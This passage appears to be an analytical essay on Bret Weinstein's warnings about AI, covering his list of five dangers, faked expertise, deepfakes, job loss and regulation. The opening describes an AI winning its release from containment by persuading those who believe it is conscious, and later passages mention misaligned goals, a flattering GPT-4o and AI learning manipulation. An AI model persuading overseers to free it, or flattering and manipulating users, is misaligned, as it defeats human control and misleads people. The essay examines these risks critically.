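The weakness he did admit is persuasion. The system might not even have to try to persuade anyone, because someone who believes it is a person held prisoner has a moral reason to let it out. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had publicly claimed that the language model he was working on had become sentient. Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, argues that Claude and ChatGPT may well have experiences, but even he begins by cautioning that humans are "agency detection machines," quick to suspect a mind behind whatever might harm them.

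A partial remedy would be to keep the people who give permission away from the system and have them decide on evidence other than what it tells them. That would stop the system from winning them over directly, but colleagues it had already won over could still persuade them. The safeguard also wouldn't protect a system that became conscious early in its development, because it is designed to protect people from the AI. If the AI could suffer, somebody would have to look after its interests as well.

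By the time of the Keating interview, Weinstein sounded as though he had given up on such measures. He said people can talk about protecting themselves or regulating AI, but "None of it matters," because "there's no stopping it now." That is hard to reconcile with his 2016 proposal, which depends on people still being able to decide whether a system matures. He still saw a use for warnings, and told Keating that he felt obliged to sober people up about AI so that they could anticipate the carnage and avoid more of it.

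## The five dangers Weinstein lists and what he would do about them

Weinstein sorts the harm he expects from AI into five dangers, though not always the same five. He listed five on *The Diary Of A CEO* in August 2024, five in the May 2025 debate on the same show, and five when he spoke to the writer Forrest Maready in August 2025, in DarkHorse Podcast's *What AI Will Do to Humanity*.

| Danger | August 2024 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
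|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People can't tell what is true | Yes | Yes, as "derangement of human intellect" | Yes, as the Cartesian crisis |
| Economic disruption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad people gain more power than good ones | Yes | Part of economic disruption | Yes |
| Faster demographic processes that end in large conflicts | No | Yes | No |

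Machine-made summaries of the August 2024 interview give different lists. Recall's *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out* (2024) ends with autonomous weapons, while Summify's summary of the same title ends with changes to human interaction and consciousness. The table follows a question-and-answer summary, also with that title, because it best matches what Weinstein told Maready.

He doesn't fear all five equally. He told Maready that he was "not terribly worried" about hostile AI, and he tended to discount misalignment too, but he called the other three "guaranteed." That seems inconsistent with his claim that nobody on Earth can predict what AI will do. He could answer that one can expect a harm without knowing exactly how it will happen, but he would then need a good argument for each of the three.

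### Hostile and misaligned AI

The danger Weinstein ranks last is a hostile AI, which would see people as competitors and decide to get rid of them. That ranking is strange for a biologist who calls AI a new species, since species often displace one another without hostility. Gray squirrels from North America have replaced red squirrels across most of England, largely by eating the same food and carrying a virus that kills the reds. Weinstein came close to this idea when he told Maready that AI might outlast people "even if it just became indifferent to us." He doesn't list indifference as a danger, though it seems more likely than hatred.

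Weinstein uses a well-known thought experiment to illustrate misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole universe into paperclips. He also gives a better variation of his own, in which someone with good intentions tells the AI that it is vital to end suffering, and the AI concludes that the only complete solution is to end everything that can suffer.

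In both stories the AI takes an instruction too literally. Today's language models are fairly good at working out what people mean, so a clumsy instruction is probably not the main risk. Training can give a model habits that nobody asked for, as it did when GPT-4o learned from flawed code. More careful instructions wouldn't fix that, so misalignment deserves a higher rank than Weinstein gives it.

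### Faked expertise

"Derangement of the human intellect" covers several kinds of harm, and Weinstein described one of them to Rogan as early as January 2023. In OGJRE's transcript he predicts that "the ability to fake expertise is going to go through the roof," which will make real insight harder to spot. Most listeners can't check what an expert says, so they go by signs such as fluency and the right vocabulary. Those signs used to take years to acquire, but once anyone can get them from a chatbot, they no longer show who understands a subject.

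He compares the result to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which a handsome man woos a woman with an uglier man's words. He expects audiences to start to value whatever AI can't prepare in advance, such as improvised jazz, a comedian's exchanges with the crowd, or an argument that goes beyond what either side rehearsed.

Theoretical computer science has since provided a good test. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Authors may still use AI, but the committee now limits them to five submissions, publishes those submissions under their names, and requires a video in which an author explains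 the work.

This is close to what Weinstein predicted, including the turn toward live performance, although an author can use AI to rehearse for a video. But the rules also show that people in the field have noticed the problem and are responding to it. And a paper can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it, just as Cyrano's poems were good whoever recited them. In mathematics, other people or a computer can check the proof. Weinstein's warning applies more strongly to history or medicine, where a plausible error can go uncorrected for years.

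His own example of real insight shows how hard it is to recognize. He praised Maready's book *The Moth in the Iron Lung*, which connects the history of polio to an invasive moth, and said readers would be less impressed by such research now that AI can imitate it. The book's theory is original and took a lot of work, but poliovirus causes polio, and vaccines have nearly eliminated the disease.

Weinstein also told Rogan that "most academics are fakers" without knowing it, and he said the pandemic proved this because whole disciplines had failed at once. The pandemic is a bad example for him, given his own false claims about ivermectin and vaccines, though experts did make mistakes, such as advising the public against masks early on. Researchers in the disciplines he dismisses settled the ivermectin question with large randomized trials, which compare patients who get a drug with similar patients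 who don't, so the answer didn't depend on who sounded expert.

### The Cartesian crisis

The Cartesian crisis takes its name from René Descartes, who realized that he had never personally tested most of what he believed. People likewise believe that Australia exists or that a medicine works because they trust a chain of other people, and the crisis comes when they can't tell which chains to trust. Weinstein thinks AI will cause this crisis by producing fake video that nobody can distinguish from real video. He asked Maready what would then happen to evidence, and even to a person's own memory of an event. He expects people to stop believing anything, rather than to believe every fake, and to become "paralyzed by cynicism" and unable to act in their own interest.

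Convincing fakes already do damage. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated copies of colleagues. The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office. Undetectable fakes make video more like text, which anyone has always been able to forge. People cope with forged text by asking who sent it and whether someone reliable will vouch for it. Having to do the same for video is worse than being able to trust it without checking, but it doesn't paralyze people as long as they still have someone reliable to ask.

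According to Summify, Weinstein argued in August 2024 that journalism and universities now often do the opposite of what they are meant to do, so AI would strike a society that had already lost its means of settling facts. This is the most important step in his argument, because deepfakes are much less dangerous where people trust good newspapers and courts. It also means that unfair attacks on those institutions help cause the crisis.

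A conversation with Rogan in February 2025, transcribed in Speak's *#2269*, shows how this can happen without AI. Rogan said that the US government had devoted $40 billion to electric car chargers and built eight. Weinstein said he wasn't surprised. Rogan's producer then read from a FactCheck.org article, according to which much of the money was still unspent, 61 chargers were working and another 14,900 were on the way. The two men then asked who was behind the website, and Weinstein wondered how anyone could get "a proper accounting." They could have found out with a short search that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center runs the site and publishes a list of its funders.

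He was more careful a few minutes later, when Rogan described software that had supposedly exposed a hidden web of money among 55,000 nonprofit groups. Weinstein rightly replied that he couldn't say what the resulting map proved, because he didn't know what one would look like if the system were healthy.

### Who shapes what people think

AI companies also influence what people believe by choosing how their models answer. In August 2024, according to Recall, Weinstein warned of a feedback loop in which AI gets better at telling people what they want to hear. He wanted AI that would tell them what they need to know. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o bore out the warning eight months later. But somebody has to decide what people need to know, and Weinstein distrusts most of those who might do it. He sees some hope in open platforms such as X, though he worries that vested interests could capture them.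 He told Maready that he uses the chatbot Grok as a search engine. Elon Musk's companies own both X and Grok, so a person who gets the news from one and checks it with the other is relying heavily on a single owner.

Weinstein says chatbots have "our API" because they speak human language. An API is the set of commands one program uses to operate another. According to a summary of his November 2025 appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience* (#2408), he said that AI has information about people's anxieties and weaknesses from what they have written, and can learn manipulation from the people who use it to manipulate others. He expected contact with AI to change how people think in ways nobody could foresee.

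He worries most about children. He told Maready that pornography made to fit a young person's exact tastes would stunt their development, because children depend on their surroundings to learn what they need to know. He also imagined an AI trained to talk and think like a parent, which the children could still be consulting at 80 about a world the parent never knew. He thinks such copies are inevitable. These fears are speculative, but they are more specific than his remarks about human thinking in general, and researchers could study them. For example, they could compare the later relationships of teenagers who use AI companions with those of similar teenagers who don't.

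### Lost jobs and stronger criminals

Weinstein told Maready that AI could eliminate "virtually every worker." Office work would go first, but humanoid robots could fit wherever people fit, so they could even take over jobs like crawling under a house to fix the plumbing. The disruption would come too fast for people to retrain.

Figures from 2025 show much less than this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied millions of US payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Yale Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, looked at the whole US workforce and found no discernible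 disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The two results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Together they show an early warning sign of the kind of harm Weinstein describes, but no general collapse. Both studies predate the agents of late 2026, which can do far more, so they can't settle what happens next.

Weinstein argues that AI gives both criminals and good people more power, but criminals have more ways to use it because they "can do anything," while good people do only what they can morally defend. In the debate, the speakers discussed scams tailored to an individual's blind spots. In August 2024, Weinstein compared the problem to computer security, where attackers often find new methods before defenders do.

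Scruples also have advantages, though. Honest people can trust one another enough to build banks and police forces, while criminals have to worry about being cheated by their partners. Weinstein partly allowed for this when he said that bad people win "absent a well architected structure in which competition unfolds." But then the outcome depends on the rules, which is hard to reconcile with calling it guaranteed.

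### Population change and war

The danger he added in May 2025 is the least developed. Podcasts Distilled describes it as the acceleration of demographic processes (changes in births, deaths and migration), which would lead to large-scale conflicts. The debate's main example was South Korea's low fertility rate, which could halve the country's population by 2100, but it isn't obvious how a shrinking population would lead to war.

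Weinstein's August 2024 remarks on universal basic income, regular government payments to everyone, suggest a better mechanism. In Recall's summary, he feared that people who still worked would resent paying for those who didn't, and would try to cut the cost by targeting them. They might come to demonize whole groups. If AI made large numbers of people economically unnecessary, the same resentment could turn violent. This is plausible, but it is more a consequence of economic disruption than a separate danger, which may be why he had dropped it from the list by August.

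### Regulation

The Diary Of A CEO's *The Professor Banned From Speaking Out* (2024) advertised the list as "the 5 existential threats of AI." In that interview, Weinstein said that failing to regulate AI is dangerous but regulating it may be even worse, because those who obey the rules could fall behind those who don't. According to Shortform's *#2269* (2025), he expressed the same doubt to Rogan in February 2025 and warned that simple solutions to complex problems often do harm. He also has little faith in the people who would write the rules, and said in the same episode that Americans had been living under "malignant governance."

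Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and thinks AI could well wipe out humanity, criticized the interview in August 2024. He called Weinstein's analysis shallow and ad hoc, and objected that Weinstein dismissed regulation of AI despite considering it a threat to the species. Little other published criticism discusses Weinstein's views on AI in detail, and most of his critics have written about COVID-19.

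Shapira is right on both points. The list mixes causes, such as misaligned AI, with effects, such as lost jobs, and its items moved around within a year. Weinstein did give a reason for his view on regulation, but he didn't apply it consistently. In the same interview, he wanted nuclear plants to move spent fuel out of cooling pools into safer dry casks, and said that good governance was needed because companies left to the market might put short-term profit first, a temptation AI companies share. The best defense of treating the two industries differently is that safety rules could make an AI company lose a race, while a power plant doesn't face that risk when it stores its fuel safely. But not every AI rule would slow a company much, and a requirement to report serious accidents, for instance, would hardly affect who wins.

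Weinstein may have changed his mind about oversight by Rogan #2408, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one machine-made summary. According to Shortform, he feared that AI would do harm if it grew without cautious and compassionate oversight, and he agreed with Musk that the world needs "good AI" to fight "bad AI." The other summary, *Joe Rogan Experience #2408*, attributes the remedy of good AI to Rogan and includes no call for oversight by Weinstein. Weinstein may also have meant oversight by the people who build AI, which would fit his earlier wish to track how these systems reach their conclusions. Either way, good AI would not replace rules, because someone would still have to decide which AI is good.

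One of the debaters, probably Masad, was more optimistic. In Video Highlight's summary, he says that companies will make AI safer because they want to make money, and will also invest in protection against malicious uses. This works when AI harms the customer, since a business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its files, but it works badly when the victim is someone else, such as the target of a scam, who didn't buy the AI that wrote it. This weakness also came up in the debate, in the point that no single company can prevent abuse across the whole market.

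Weinstein hopes for "wise AI." He told Maready that developers should raise AI much as parents raise children, in a closed environment where it learns that its well-being depends on humanity's. They would release only AI that passed this test. He recalled that Randolph Nesse, a pioneer of evolutionary medicine, had suggested the domestication of dogs as a model. Weinstein thought this too optimistic, but still wanted to know what would make AI "man's second best friend." Like his 2016 safeguard, the plan would need regulators with the power to stop a hurried company from skipping the test.

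### Advice to individuals

Weinstein doubts that governments will help, so much of his advice is for individuals. He recommends general skills and prototyping to both adults and children. Recall adds that students should finish real projects and show employers a portfolio, and Summify adds that people can combine fields to create their own niche.

This is sensible advice for a turbulent job market, but it wouldn't help many people if AI replaced virtually every worker, as he also predicts. Several years in one field may also be better protection than a little knowledge of many. In the payroll figures, experienced workers kept their jobs in the same occupations where beginners lost ground, possibly because they knew things about their trade that AI hadn't learned.

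Whatever happens to jobs, Weinstein wants people to have close friends whom they see in person. On Rogan #2408 he said people need at least one relationship with no AI in the middle of it. Someone who knows a friend well is harder to fool with a fake message from that friend. Weinstein also never says "please" or "thank you" to a chatbot, so that he won't start treating it as a person.

Maready proposed going much further, with "Amish 2.0" communities that would stop at the technology of about 1989, keeping electricity and minivans but not the internet. He expected AI to collapse eventually because it would leave people unable to maintain it. Weinstein called the plan a rational gamble but said that robots might take over the maintenance, and that if AI didn't collapse, the people who had avoided it would be the least prepared for the world it had made. Weinstein hasn't taken the gamble himself,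 and told Maready that Grok could answer in a minute questions that would take him a week with Google.
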